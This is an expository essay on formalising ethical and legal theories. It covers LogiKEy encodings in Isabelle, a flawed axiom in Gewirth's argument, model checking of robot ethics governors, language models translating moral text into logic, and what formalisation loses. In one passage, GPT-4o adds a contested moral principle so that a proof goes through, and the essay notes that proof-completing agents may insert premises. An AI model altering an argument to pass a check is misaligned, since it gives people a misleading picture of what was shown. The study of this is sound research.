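Writing a separate theorem prover for each of the many deontic logics would take a great deal of work. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) presents LogiKEy, a method that reuses existing software instead. LogiKEy defines each deontic logic inside higher-order logic, which extends ordinary logic by letting "for all" and "there is" range over properties and functions as well as things.

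The method treats a statement as a function that takes a possible world and returns true or false. A few definitions are then enough for a simple deontic logic:

```
¬p        :=  λw. ¬(p w)
p → q     :=  λw. (p w → q w)
O p       :=  λw. ∀v (R w v → p v)
valid p   :=  ∀w (p w)
```

Here "λw." introduces a function of the world w, and "R w v" means that the world v is acceptable from the standpoint of w. The third line restates the usual definition of O. If the encoder also assumes that every world has at least one acceptable world, the result is standard deontic logic.

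The encoder works in Isabelle, the proof assistant that Singh used for Kant. A tool called Sledgehammer passes a conjecture to automatic provers to look for a proof. Another tool, Nitpick, looks for a countermodel, which is a small invented situation where the conjecture is false. For example, let p be "the robot wakes the patient", and suppose somebody conjectures Op → p, meaning that the robot does whatever it ought to do. A countermodel needs only two worlds:

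```
worlds       w1, w2
acceptable   only w2, from both worlds
p            false in w1, true in w2
```

In w1 the robot ought to wake the patient and doesn't.

To check that the axioms are consistent, the encoder uses Nitpick to search for a model in which they are all true. Finding one shows that they are consistent, because a contradictory theory has no model. A failed search does not show that they are inconsistent, because the only models may be infinite or too large for the search, as was presumably the case with Lawniczak's logic of time and agency. No procedure can answer every question in higher-order logic, though Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre report that this is often not a problem.

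LogiKEy has three layers: the logics, the ethical or legal theories written in them, and the applications. When a problem appears in a higher layer, the encoder may have to change a lower one, including the logic itself. In *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026) use Chisholm's paradox this way in class, to motivate the move from standard to dyadic deontic logic.

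### Gewirth's argument in Isabelle

LogiKEy's larger case study is an argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who tried to derive a moral principle from non-moral premises about what it is to act:

1. I act for some purpose, so I am an agent.
2. My purpose is good in my eyes.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose whatever.
4. My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods for me.
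5. I therefore have a claim right to them.
6. Every agent has the same right.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, encoded this argument in Carmo and Jones's deontic logic. Because the argument depends on the word "I", they added David Kaplan's logic for such words, in which a sentence is valid if it is true whoever utters it. In simplified notation, their axioms are:

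```
A    Agent(a) → always Agent(a)
G1   ActsFor(a, P) → Good(a, P)
G2   Good(a, P) ∧ Needs(a, X, P) → Good(a, X(a))
G3   Possible(P) → O(P | always Good(a, P))
F1   Needs(a, FWB, P)
F2   Possible(FWB(a))
F3   Possible(¬FWB(a))
C1   O P → O Can(P)
C2   ∃b Interferes(b, P) ↔ ¬Can(P)
```

FWB is freedom and well-being, and "always" means "whoever is speaking". "Possible" means possible in principle, while "Can" means possible in the actual circumstances. By definition, someone has a claim right to something if it ought to be that nobody interferes with their having it. Once the program has established that my freedom and well-being are always good for me, the right follows in three steps:

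```
1   always Good(me, FWB(me))
2   O FWB(me)                            from 1, by G3, F2 and F3
3   O Can(FWB(me))                       from 2, by C1
4   O ¬∃b Interferes(b, FWB(me))         from 3, by C2
```

Nothing in the proof depends on who "me" is, so the conclusion extends to every agent.

Three of these axioms fill gaps that Fuenmayor and Benzmüller found while reconstructing the proof. They needed G3 to connect what is good with what ought to be, and C2 to specify what interference is. They also had to strengthen Kant's principle that "ought" implies "can", from the claim that an obligatory thing is possible to the claim, in C1, that it ought to be possible. The change brings the encoding closer to Gewirth, who wrote that if I ought to do something, I also ought to be free to do it.

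Nitpick found a model of the axioms with one individual and two worlds, so the axioms are consistent. Isabelle then proved from them that every agent has a claim right to freedom and well-being, and it can recheck the whole proof in under a second.

But the axioms imply claims that Gewirth did not make. Under C2, whenever something is impossible in the circumstances, somebody is interfering with it. If a landslide traps a walker, the theory therefore implies that somebody is interfering with the walker's escape.

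G3 has a worse fault, because it implies that whatever is possible is always good for everyone. In Carmo and Jones's logic, O(P | Q) is true only if P and Q can be true together. The condition "always Good(a, P)" is true either in every world or in none, and if it were true in none, the obligation in G3 would be false. By F2, freedom and well-being are possible, so they are good for every individual, including one that never acts. Line 1 therefore follows without the premise that I act for a purpose, and one step of the printed proof cites F2, G3 and the rule about O(P | Q). By F3, lacking freedom and well-being is also possible, so it too is good for everyone, and the same steps give everyone a claim right to lack them. Nitpick could still find a model because Carmo and Jones's logic tolerates such conflicting obligations.

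The fault is easy to repair by moving the condition:

```
G3*  Possible(P) ∧ always Good(a, P) → O(P | always Good(a, P))
```

Line 1 now has to be proved separately, which the other axioms make possible. An agent is an agent whoever is speaking (A), so it acts for some purpose in each context. That purpose is good for the agent (G1), and the agent needs freedom and well-being for it (F1), so these are good as well (G2). Gewirth's conclusion still follows, but only for agents, and a right to lack freedom and well-being can no longer be derived in this way.

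The first version was faulty, even though it was consistent and had a correct, machine-checked proof of the intended theorem. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller themselves describe a method that would have exposed the fault by testing whether a theory proves what it should and fails to prove what it shouldn't. The method depends on someone thinking of the right non-theorem to try. A search tool had also confirmed that Singh's universal law was consistent, but the axiom still prohibited far too much.

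### Model checking an ethical program

Checking a program against its theory is a separate job. Dennis and colleagues define an ethical reasoner as a function:

```
ER(situation, encoding, actions) = recommended or allowed actions
```

The encoding contains the values or rules, such as a utility for each outcome, and the function applies them. A recommendation can be bad because the function misapplies the rules or because the rules themselves are bad, even if the function applies them correctly.

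To check the function, Dennis, Fisher and their colleagues use model checking, in which software goes through every possible run of a program to test whether a property always holds. Ordinary testing tries only some runs. Dennis's example is a robot that stops if it believes there is an obstacle and follows a path if it believes there is one. The robot can hold both beliefs, either one or neither, and a model checker can confirm that it tries to stop in the two cases where it believes there is an obstacle. Because the result covers only beliefs and attempts, it does not establish that the camera will notice the obstacle or that the brakes will work.

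The main property to check in an ethical program is that it always chooses the least bad option according to its own theory. One of the team's robots watches a person who may walk towards danger, and suggests points where it could intercept them. A component called a governor ranks these suggestions by Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics: do not harm humans or let them come to harm, obey orders, and protect yourself. Dennis and Fisher call these laws a test code with obvious shortcomings. To check the governor, the researchers replaced the rest of the robot with an environment that supplied two or three suggested tasks and every combination of rankings. Under each law, either task in a pair may be better or the two may be equal, so two tasks and three laws give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. The model checker confirmed, for example, that whenever the governor chose a task that broke the third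 law, every alternative broke the first or second.

Ethan, an earlier program for uncrewed aircraft, ranks plans by the principles they violate. *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, a set of slides by Dennis, describes three ways in which the team varied the input:

- They gave the plans no names and tried every combination of violated principles.
- They fixed the plans and their consequences, and varied which plans were available.
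- They fixed the plans and consequences, and varied whether each plan succeeded.

In the first and third set-ups, the aircraft always chose the least unethical option. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) similarly reports that Ethan chose a plan that violated a principle only if all the other options were worse.

The second set-up covered an emergency landing, where harming people is the worst violation and damaging property the mildest:

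| Landing site | Principle violated |
|---|---|
| Empty field | None |
| Empty public road | Do not damage property |
| Field with power lines | Do not damage property |
| Field with people in it | Do not harm people |

With four possible landing sites, there are 15 combinations in which at least one is available. The model checker confirmed that the aircraft lands on the road only when no empty field is available. The ranking treats the road and the power lines as equally bad, but Dennis and Fisher mention that a landing among the power lines might hit other aircraft on the ground. If somebody is sitting in one of those aircraft, the label in the table is wrong. The model checker takes the labels as given, so it would still report that the program obeys its policy.

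A bad policy can therefore pass checks of this kind. The smart home that did not evacuate people from a fire applied the doctrine of double effect correctly, so a check of its reasoning would have found no mistake. Dennis and Fisher use this case to argue against the idea that a system is correct once the people affected have approved its values. Each line of the house's model looks reasonable, including a small cost for electricity, and a resident could easily approve the model without foreseeing the result.

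They therefore recommend checking specific scenarios as well, such as whether the house always evacuates people in a fire, whatever the time of day or other background facts. Dennis's slides add sanity checks, which test whether the program respects overriding safety concerns and the law. These checks can reveal a bad encoding only if somebody specifies the right answer in advance. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a machine that adapts to its users' values could rerun a standard set of scenarios after each change and warn people if the new values gave strange results.

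Some properties hold only under an assumption about the world. In another study, a robot had to keep a person from falling into a hole. The property was that the person does not fall if the robot can always find a safe path to them when it believes they are in danger. The team then used a different tool to calculate the probability of a fall.

### Comparing the theory with agreed cases

A theory can be consistent, and a program can follow its rules, without matching what the philosopher wrote. The usual evidence for a match is agreement about cases. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes the "ethical Turing test" proposed by Anderson and colleagues, in which a machine and an ethicist face the same dilemmas and the machine passes if a significant number of its answers match the ethicist's. GenEth's 28 questions were a test of this kind. A machine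 can pass despite making a serious mistake. For example, an automated house that answers 99 everyday questions correctly but leaves people in a fire still agrees with the ethicist 99% of the time. A formalisation can also produce matching answers for the wrong reasons, as the first version of Gewirth's argument did.

When a formalisation conflicts with a judgement about a case, the encoding, the theory or the judgement may be at fault. John Rawls used the term reflective equilibrium for the state people reach by adjusting their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together. The smart home's developers could change the encoding by making the use of electricity a separate consequence of the lights being on. They could change the theory so that the ban on harmful means covers only harm to people. They could also give up the judgement that the house should evacuate everyone,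 but nobody would do that. In a less obvious case, such as the drone that may not sacrifice itself, people might give up the judgement.

What to adjust also depends on the purpose. Kant held that one may not lie even to a murderer who asks where his victim is. Someone who wants a faithful formalisation of Kant has to test for this verdict. Singh's system fails that test, which was not among her eight tests of faithfulness, but someone who wants a good adviser may prefer her result.

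Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto call the cycle of formalising, testing and revising "computational hermeneutics", because each version the software accepts or rejects helps make the meaning of an informal idea explicit. For example, when the proof of Gewirth's argument failed with "ought implies can", the encoders returned to his text and found support for the stronger principle. As with explication, the cycle may end in more than one acceptable version.

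No proof can show that the process has produced a faithful formalisation, because a proof relates formulas to other formulas and the original theory is in prose. If someone translated the prose into formulas, a computer could compare the two formal versions, but people would still have to judge whether the new one matches the prose. *Faithful Logic Embeddings in HOL* (Benzmüller, 2025) uses Isabelle to prove "faithfulness" automatically, but between different encodings of one modal logic. This is possible because that logic already has an exact definition.

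Checking an encoding against cases can never be complete, because two encodings can agree on every case tried and differ on the next. The evidence is better when the cases were not used to write the encoding and when some of them test for verdicts the theory should not give. For example, an encoder who has checked that every agent has Gewirth's right should also check that a stone does not have it.

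### Language models that translate moral text into logic

Writing the formulas used to need a specialist, and language models can now draft them. Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, studied how much the choice of logic matters. They collected 103 short arguments, 47 of them about bioethics. Each consists of premises, a conclusion and an explanation of how one leads to the other. The system has four stages:

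1. A language model translates the argument into the chosen logic.
2. Software checks the syntax and looks for contradictions in the premises.
3. Isabelle tries to derive the conclusion.
4. If the proof fails, the model sees the step that failed and rewrites the explanation, up to three times.

The study used two models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V1, and four logics embedded with LogiKEy. The table gives the share of arguments that ended in a successful proof.

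| Logic | GPT-4o, all | DeepSeek, all | GPT-4o, bioethics | DeepSeek, bioethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | 40% | 43% | 13% | 15% |
| Standard deontic logic | 78% | 77% | 77% | 68% |
| Dyadic logic with ranked worlds | 51% | 60% | 38% | 53% |
| Carmo and Jones's logic | 75% | 61% | 83% | 66% |

First-order logic has no operator for "ought", so the model must add even basic rules, such as that whatever is obligatory is permitted. First-order logic did best on the ten common-sense arguments, with 80% for GPT-4o and 90% for DeepSeek, compared with 50% and 70% in standard deontic logic. The more elaborate logics also led to more syntax errors, up to 19% for DeepSeek with Carmo and Jones's logic. Both models are old as of late 2026, and newer ones would probably do better in all four logics.

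These figures measure whether Isabelle found a proof, not whether the formulas match the text's meaning. The fourth stage can change the argument. In one case, a patient who is severely confused by a high fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. The premises are that one should respect autonomy and that promoting others' well-being is good, and the conclusion is that one ought to give the treatment. Isabelle found a proof only with Carmo and Jones's logic, after GPT-4o added that the duty to provide life-saving treatment takes precedence when a refusal is not autonomous.

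That sentence is a new moral principle, and a debatable one. It would also apply to a confused patient who had refused the same treatment in writing while well. Isabelle confirmed only that the conclusion follows once the principle is added. The check for contradictions would not catch a model that assumed the conclusion outright. One could measure the problem by asking the same system to justify the opposite conclusions. If it often succeeded, a high success rate on the original conclusions would be little evidence that the translations are good.

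In an earlier study, *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024) used the language model for a smaller task, starting from SLEEC rules that people had already written. The software that checks such rules treats every event as unrelated to the others, so it does not detect the conflict between a rule that requires a device with a low battery to mute its notifications and one that requires it to send the user a warning. Feng and colleagues used the model to suggest which events or measures exclude, imply or precede one another, and a second program removed logically inconsistent suggestions.

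The model proposed 103 relations for nine real systems. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist reviewed them, and a majority accepted 53. Adding these relations revealed 13 new problems in the rules: six rules that would always cause a conflict when triggered, and seven redundant ones. The reviewers judged all 13 to be relevant. They had co-authored the paper but had not helped to develop the method.

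About half of the relations that the model suggested were wrong, but reviewing them took at most half an hour per system, so the method was useful as long as people checked its output. Nobody counted the relations that the model missed. It suggested none for the dressing robot, whose rules use 96 events and measures.

### Why large mathematical proofs do not settle the matter

AI agents have since become much better at formal writing, and in 2026 they formalised very large mathematical proofs, including the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* notes that people had expected that formalisation to take years, partly because proofs written by people leave out obvious steps that a proof assistant requires.

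Agents that can do this could encode a moral theory, or fifty rival versions of one, with little effort. But in mathematics most of the work is in the proof, and a reader who trusts the proof assistant doesn't need to read the proof, only to check that the formal statement of the theorem, with its definitions, matches what mathematicians mean. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Mathematicians agree on what these terms mean, so they can quickly check a formal statement of the theorem.

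In Gewirth's case the proof is short. The difficulty lies in the nine axioms, because there is no agreed definition of "good" or "interferes" to check them against. A faster prover would not have exposed the faulty G3, since the theorem can be proved with either the faulty or the repaired version. An agent that aims only to finish the proof may make matters worse, because adding a premise is often the easiest way to complete a moral argument.

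Automated formalisation is still useful for the comparison with cases. Agents could write many encodings of the same text, run them on thousands of cases, and show people only the cases where the encodings disagree. They could also search for absurd consequences, such as a claim right to lack freedom. People would then spend their time judging verdicts and rereading the original text instead of writing formulas. They would still have to decide which encoding is right about each disputed case, and comparing encodings would not reveal a mistake they all shared.

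## What is lost in translation

Comparing encodings on cases reveals only differences in their verdicts. An encoding can return the right verdict every time and still leave out something that mattered in the original theory. There are five main kinds of loss:

| Loss | Example | Can a richer language restore it? |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | A program rejects a lie because the lie has a low score | Yes, if the encoder records the right reasons |
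| Useful vagueness | "In a few minutes" becomes "within 5 minutes" | Partly, by leaving borderline cases to a person |
| Terms that describe and evaluate at once | "Cruel" becomes "causes pain on purpose" | Only by keeping the term and having somebody apply it |
| Values without a common scale | A chapel and a gym both get points | Yes, with a ranking that has gaps |
| Openness to revision | A rule stays in force after its authors would have dropped it | Partly, because software can detect a problem but not decide what to give up |

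### The same verdicts for different reasons

Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, give an exact definition of the format that they had presented at Dagstuhl. A function N gives the properties that matter in each context K, and a ranking compares sets of properties. To judge an option x, one takes the properties that x has in K and keeps those that matter, which gives the set N(x, K). The permissible options are then:

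```
R(K) = every option x in K such that
       N(x, K) ranks at least as high as N(y, K) for every option y in K
```

For a utilitarian, the only property that matters is an option's total welfare, and more ranks above less.

A property can also depend on what else is available. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a guest at a dinner party may take any piece of cake except the biggest:

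| Pieces on offer | Permissible |
|---|---|
| Large, medium, small | Medium, small |
| Medium, small | Small |

No ranking of the pieces themselves gives both verdicts, because the medium piece would have to be both as good as the small one and worse than it. The rule also lacks the Chernoff property, because removing the large piece makes the medium one impermissible. All five consequentialist principles in the study by Limarga and colleagues have the Chernoff property. Dietrich and List can represent the rule with the property "is the biggest piece on offer".

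Two theories can agree about R in every context but disagree about N. Suppose a robot works in two care homes. The residents of Elm House have asked to hear bad news plainly, and those of Oak House have asked to be spared it. The robot can tell a resident the truth about a test result or give a comforting false answer.

| | Elm House | Oak House |
|---|---|---|
| What matters in theory A | Honesty | Comfort |
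| What matters in theory B | Doing what the residents asked | Doing what the residents asked |
| Verdict of both theories | Tell the truth | Give the comforting answer |

Dietrich and List prove that for any theory in their format in which different properties matter in different contexts, there is another with the same candidate properties and the same verdicts in which the same properties matter everywhere. It can be constructed by counting all the properties as relevant in every context, including properties of the context itself, and putting the differences into the ranking. For theory A, "honest, in Elm House" would rank above "comforting, in Elm House", and the order would be reversed for Oak House. So even a complete list of correct verdicts is not enough to determine whether what matters varies between contexts.

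The difference matters in practice when somebody extends the theories. If a third home opens and its residents have made no request, theory B permits either answer, but theory A gives none until somebody decides whether honesty or comfort matters there.

A program that stores N and the ranking can also print the reasons for its verdict, so a richer language can restore justification. But the format also allows bad reasons. If any property is allowed, an encoder can reproduce any set of verdicts with properties like "is the false answer in Oak House", which explain nothing. Dietrich and List therefore require a prior decision about which properties could matter morally. Even sensible properties do not guarantee the right reasons. Olson's formula, for example, gave Karli a duty to help people for the sake of her own leisure.

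### Turning duties into rankings

Many programs can only maximise a score, so their designers have a practical reason to rewrite duties as rankings of outcomes, which philosophers call consequentialising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes a simple method of ranking the outcome of every act the original theory permits above the outcome of every alternative it forbids. The agent then has to choose an act whose outcome no alternative outranks. An outcome includes the act itself, so if Abe breaks a promise, "Abe broke his promise" is part of the outcome.

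The ranking often has to differ from person to person. Suppose Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. Under common-sense morality, it would be wrong for him to do so, even though two broken promises are worse than one. Abe's ranking must therefore place his breaking his own promise below Bert and Carl breaking theirs, but a bystander's ranking need not.

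Philosophers disagree about whether recasting a moral theory loses anything. Jamie Dreier thinks it doesn't. Dreier treats two theories that always give the same verdicts as one theory in two notations, like a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit, because Dreier thinks we have no idea of a good outcome apart from the idea of what to choose. Douglas Portmore thinks that theories with the same verdicts can still explain them differently, and that the consequentialist explanation is often better. Mark Colyvan, Damian Cox and Katie Steele recast theories only to use decision theory, and admit that their models "either misrepresent or make opaque" the original justifications.

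An example in the encyclopedia counts against Dreier. One theory holds that acts are right because God wills them, and that God wills the greatest happiness. Another holds that acts are right because they produce the greatest happiness. Both permit the same acts. But if people became convinced that God wanted them to torture children, only believers in the first theory would have to conclude that torture was right.

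Another objection concerns the order of explanation. W. D. Ross argued that we should think a broken promise is bad only because breaking promises is wrong. If so, its badness cannot explain why it is wrong. The objection clearly applies to the simple recipe, which takes the ranking from the verdicts. Portmore can answer it by arguing for the ranking independently, for instance because people have a special responsibility for their own actions. A programmer who adjusts penalties until the program gives the right answers has no such argument.

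Schroeder, in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, identifies a more specific loss. Suppose a theory tells doctors to do as much good as they can but never to treat a child against the parents' wishes. With invented numbers, a single ranking looks like this:

| Act | Children protected | Breaks the rule | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade as many parents as possible | 80 | No | 1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | No | 2 |
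| Vaccinate every child in secret | 100 | Yes | 3 |
| Vaccinate half the children in secret | 50 | Yes | 4 |

The last column does not show that vaccinating every child in secret would have protected the most children. Schroeder calls such acts "better-but-wrong" and suggests that they may deserve a different response from other wrongs, such as in how we punish or forgive them. The program can easily preserve this information by keeping the two middle columns, but in practice people may not look at them again. Schroeder points out that the logician Paul McNamara, who merges such orderings into one, briefly mentioned returning to the separate orderings but apparently never did so in print.

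Extra columns do not help when the new format changes what the theory evaluates. Colyvan, Cox and Steele ask how a duty-based theory should rank an act that has a 50% chance of fulfilling an obligation and a 50% chance of being morally neutral. Schroeder replies that this case cannot arise for a Kantian who judges maxims, because the maxim is the same whatever happens afterwards. So a programmer who enters a probability of 0.5 has replaced the Kantian theory with a different one.

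### Vague terms, thick terms and values without a common scale

Vagueness is often useful. A care home can agree that staff should answer call bells "promptly" without agreeing on a number of seconds, and a nurse handling an emergency can take it into account when judging what counts as prompt.

Dietrich and List consider a form of utilitarianism that gives "good enough" an exact threshold. An option is permissible if its total welfare is at least 0.8 times that of every alternative. If three options are worth 100, 80 and 79, the theory permits the one worth 80 and forbids the one worth 79. Adding an option worth 101 raises the threshold to 80.8 and makes the option worth 80 impermissible, though few people who had called it good enough would change their minds for that reason.

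A designer can restore some of the vagueness with three zones. The program might permit options above 0.85, forbid those below 0.75 and ask a person about the rest. These limits are also exact, but crossing one changes who decides instead of turning a permission directly into a ban. The method works only if a person is available to answer.

Words like "cruel" and "dignified", which philosophers call thick terms, describe an act and evaluate it at the same time. The obvious translation separates the two, turning "cruel" into "causes pain on purpose" plus "bad". But a physiotherapist may cause pain on purpose without being cruel, and a carer who ignores a frightened patient out of indifference may be cruel without intending any pain. Only someone who already understands what is bad about cruelty can correct the description. McDowell raises the same difficulty about kindness.

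Dietrich and List define one thick term, "disrespectful", for a particular purpose. An option is disrespectful if there is an alternative under which nobody would lose nearly as much as somebody loses under this option. They apply the term to three ways of helping people:

- Cure one young person of a terminal illness, with a total welfare of 5,000.
- Save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, with a total welfare of 10,000.
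- Save several billion people from a very slight impairment, with a total welfare of 15,000.

The theory ranks options that are not disrespectful above those that are, and then ranks the options within each group by welfare. Saving billions from a slight impairment counts as disrespectful only if curing the young person is also possible.

| On offer | Permissible |
|---|---|
| Terminal illness, considerable impairment | Considerable impairment |
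| Considerable impairment, slight impairment | Slight impairment |
| Terminal illness, slight impairment | Terminal illness |
| All three | Considerable impairment |

The definition captures the intuition that nobody should let a young person die to spare other people a trivial problem. It does not cover making fun of a patient, which may hardly affect her welfare. The phrase "nearly as much" is also still vague. To keep the term's whole meaning, whoever does the encoding has to leave it undefined and have somebody who understands it, or perhaps a language model, apply it to each case.

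Some values also seem to have no common scale. Suppose a care home can turn a spare room into a chapel or a gym, and the residents think that neither is better. They may still think so if the gym gets one more exercise bike, although the extra bike would make the gym better if the two had been equally good. Ordinary scores cannot represent this, because if two options have the same score, adding a point to one makes it the better option.

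A ranking with gaps can represent it, and Dietrich and List's format allows gaps. The encoder then has to decide what a gap means:

| Definition of "permissible" | Chapel or gym | Chapel, gym or gym with an extra bike |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks at least as high as every alternative | Neither | None |
| No alternative ranks higher | Both | Chapel, gym with an extra bike |

Dietrich and List mainly use the definition in the first row and discuss the one in the second row in an appendix. The language restores the gap but does not determine whether the care home faces a dilemma or has a free choice.

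### Rules that people would have revised

A person who applies a principle can notice that the result is wrong and change the principle. Bonnemains and colleagues describe ethics as mostly a thinking process that requires people to raise questions and consider situations case by case. A formalised theory records the conclusions that process had reached when the theory was formalised.

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows what revision involves. A theory implies that turning my daughter in to the police is morally better, but I judge that I ought to prefer the outcome in which I don't. If the better act must be the one with the preferable outcome, I have to give up either the theory's verdict or my preference. Software can report the conflict, as GenEth does when two cases contradict each other. It could also apply rules for resolving conflicts, but somebody has to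 write those rules and revise them when they give bad results.

For some machines, being unable to revise their own rules is an advantage, because a model checker's result covers only the rules it checked.

A formula can also be hard to revise once it is in use. Schroeder's example is the disability-adjusted life year, a measure of health that economists use to compare medical programmes. The simplest method adds up years of healthy life without regard to who receives them, so one extra year each for 100 people counts the same as ten extra years each for ten people. In 1996 Christopher Murray proposed adjusting the measure for ethical values only where there was a consensus. He cited considerable evidence that most people care about how health is distributed, but he found it conflicting and left distribution out. His rule therefore allowed distribution to be left out without justification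 unless someone could show a consensus for including it.

### Can a machine act for the right reasons?

Some philosophers believe that machines lack something that no notation could supply. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made this argument about weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. They also argue that moral judgement cannot be codified, but their argument about reasons is meant to hold even for a weapon that always decides correctly:

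1. Anyone who kills in war should do so for the right reasons.
2. To act for a reason, an agent needs a certain attitude towards it, such as believing that it counts in favour of the act.
3. Machines do not have such attitudes.
4. There is therefore a serious moral objection to letting machines decide whom to kill.

To support the first step, they imagine a soldier who attacks only legitimate targets but does so out of racial hatred. Most people would object to deploying him, although he breaks no rule.

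The second step combines two requirements, and a machine can meet only the first, which is that the decision depends on the relevant fact. If a soldier holds fire because an enemy has surrendered, he would have fired if the enemy had not. A program's decisions can depend on surrender in the same way, and an inspector can check this by changing that one fact in the input. The program does not meet the second requirement, because it has no concern for the person who surrendered. But the racist soldier is disturbing because he has a bad reason, and a machine with no attitudes does not have a bad reason either. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) similarly argues that a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reason is morally preferable to ordinary troops, who are likely but not certain to act for the right one.

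The argument also has an awkward consequence, which Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept. It applies to a landmine that can distinguish soldiers from civilians, but not to an ordinary mine, which kills whoever steps on it. They agree that the discriminating mine would still be better at sparing civilians. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, considers the argument unsound. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins acknowledge that critics have struggled to explain why it matters morally whether a machine or a human kills a combatant.

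The most practical reply is that a weapon only needs to behave acceptably. The post *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, describes a hypothetical soldier who has sound moral judgement but picks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine without moral judgement that does so 5% of the time. It is hard to justify the soldier's additional mistakes to their victims by saying that the soldier had better reasons. *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* similarly requires a military robot to do better than the average soldier, not to be perfect. It cites a US Army medical study from the Iraq War in which troops admitted to war crimes and reported seeing others.

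Bonnemains and colleagues are sceptical of claims that a machine could be "more ethical" than a human, because such claims assume that all ethical considerations fit on one scale. Their doubt matters if a machine hits fewer civilians than a human soldier does but more often attacks people who are trying to surrender. If the machine makes fewer mistakes of every kind, no common scale is needed to compare them. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that a large enough advantage could outweigh their objection, so the dispute is mainly about how large it has to be. Their argument is most relevant when the soldier and the machine make the same number of mistakes.

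### Decisions that belong to a person

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) argues that ethics is not a matter of getting correct answers from a procedure, and compares three people who need help. Brian uses an app to calculate the cost of a mortgage. Charles takes his car to a garage and follows the engineer's advice. Adam's father is in a coma. With more treatment he would probably live for another ten years in poorer health, and without it his organs could save three people. Adam enters the details into an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, does what it recommends and sleeps well.

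Brian and Charles have acted sensibly, but Adam's behaviour seems shallow. Sparrow, drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, argues that any competent person could solve Brian's or Charles's problem for them, while a moral decision belongs to the person who faces it. On this view, if the mortgage app makes a mistake, Brian can tell himself that he acted reasonably. But if Adam later believes that he did wrong, the remorse is his, and it is no comfort that the app usually gives good advice.

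Sparrow also thinks that the value of moral advice depends on who gives it. The same sentence can be profound from somebody who has lived through a similar decision but empty from anyone else. A machine has no such experience and cannot feel remorse, so Sparrow concludes that it can have no moral authority and cannot make moral decisions of its own. In Sparrow's view, ethics is still not a matter of opinion, because Adam can get the answer wrong, which is why the decision is hard.

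The example may show less than Sparrow wants, because Adam's fault may lie in handing over the decision at all, rather than in handing it to a machine. He would be just as shallow if he did whatever a wise uncle told him and thought no more about it. Sparrow agrees that people may ask for moral advice, and that books or machines can help to frame a problem. An app could list the considerations that apply and the points where the main theories disagree, and leave the choice to Adam. If the advice came with reasons, he could check whether they applied to his father, and the source would matter less. Sparrow replies that such advice often fails to move people.

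A formal language can partly account for who is deciding. In Dietrich and List's format, the context can include the agent's identity, so a theory could permit a son to do what it forbids a doctor to do. But when a program is given a person's identity as input, the decision it produces is still not that person's own.

Sparrow's conclusion is compatible with much of machine ethics. Sparrow accepts that machines can treat people with more or less respect, and that engineers can do better or worse at designing them to achieve chosen goals. On this account, the designers and users make the moral decisions and are responsible for the results, even in situations they did not foresee. Sparrow adds that this may be a strong reason not to use AI where the stakes are high.

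### What formalising gains, and when a loss is harmless

Formalising a theory also reveals things that are easy to overlook in prose. Bonnemains and colleagues point out that it requires people to remove ambiguities and identify implicit assumptions. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller found gaps in Gewirth's argument this way, and Mirani and colleagues had to resolve an ambiguity in their rule about windows.

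Disagreements become more exact too. Suppose two carers agree that the robot should not bring Mia another drink. One thinks a request from somebody so drunk does not matter at all. The other thinks it matters, but less than her health. In Dietrich and List's terms, they disagree about N. We can test this by asking what the robot should do if Mia requests lemonade, which would do her no harm. Only the second carer thinks her request is a reason to bring it.

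Whether a loss does harm depends on what the program is for. If a machine handles only a few kinds of situation, a correct list of verdicts may be enough, as long as the people responsible for it record the reasons. The missing reasons matter when someone wants to appeal against a decision or use the machine in a place like the third care home.

One can test whether an exact threshold is harmless by varying it. If people would accept any limit between 20 and 60 seconds for answering a call bell, and the robot always takes about ten, the exact number makes no difference. One can test a definition of a thick term, such as "cruel", against the acts the machine can perform. A robot that only opens and closes curtains has few ways to be cruel, so a crude definition may cover all of them. The same definition would be dangerous in a robot that talks to patients. A common scale is harmless where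 one option is better in every respect, because any reasonable weights give the same result.

These conditions are much harder to meet for a general-purpose system. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that a machine that is both generally intelligent and good has to make its own moral judgements. Even if this is wrong, nobody can list in advance all the situations such a machine will meet, so nobody can check that its definitions and thresholds are harmless in all of them.
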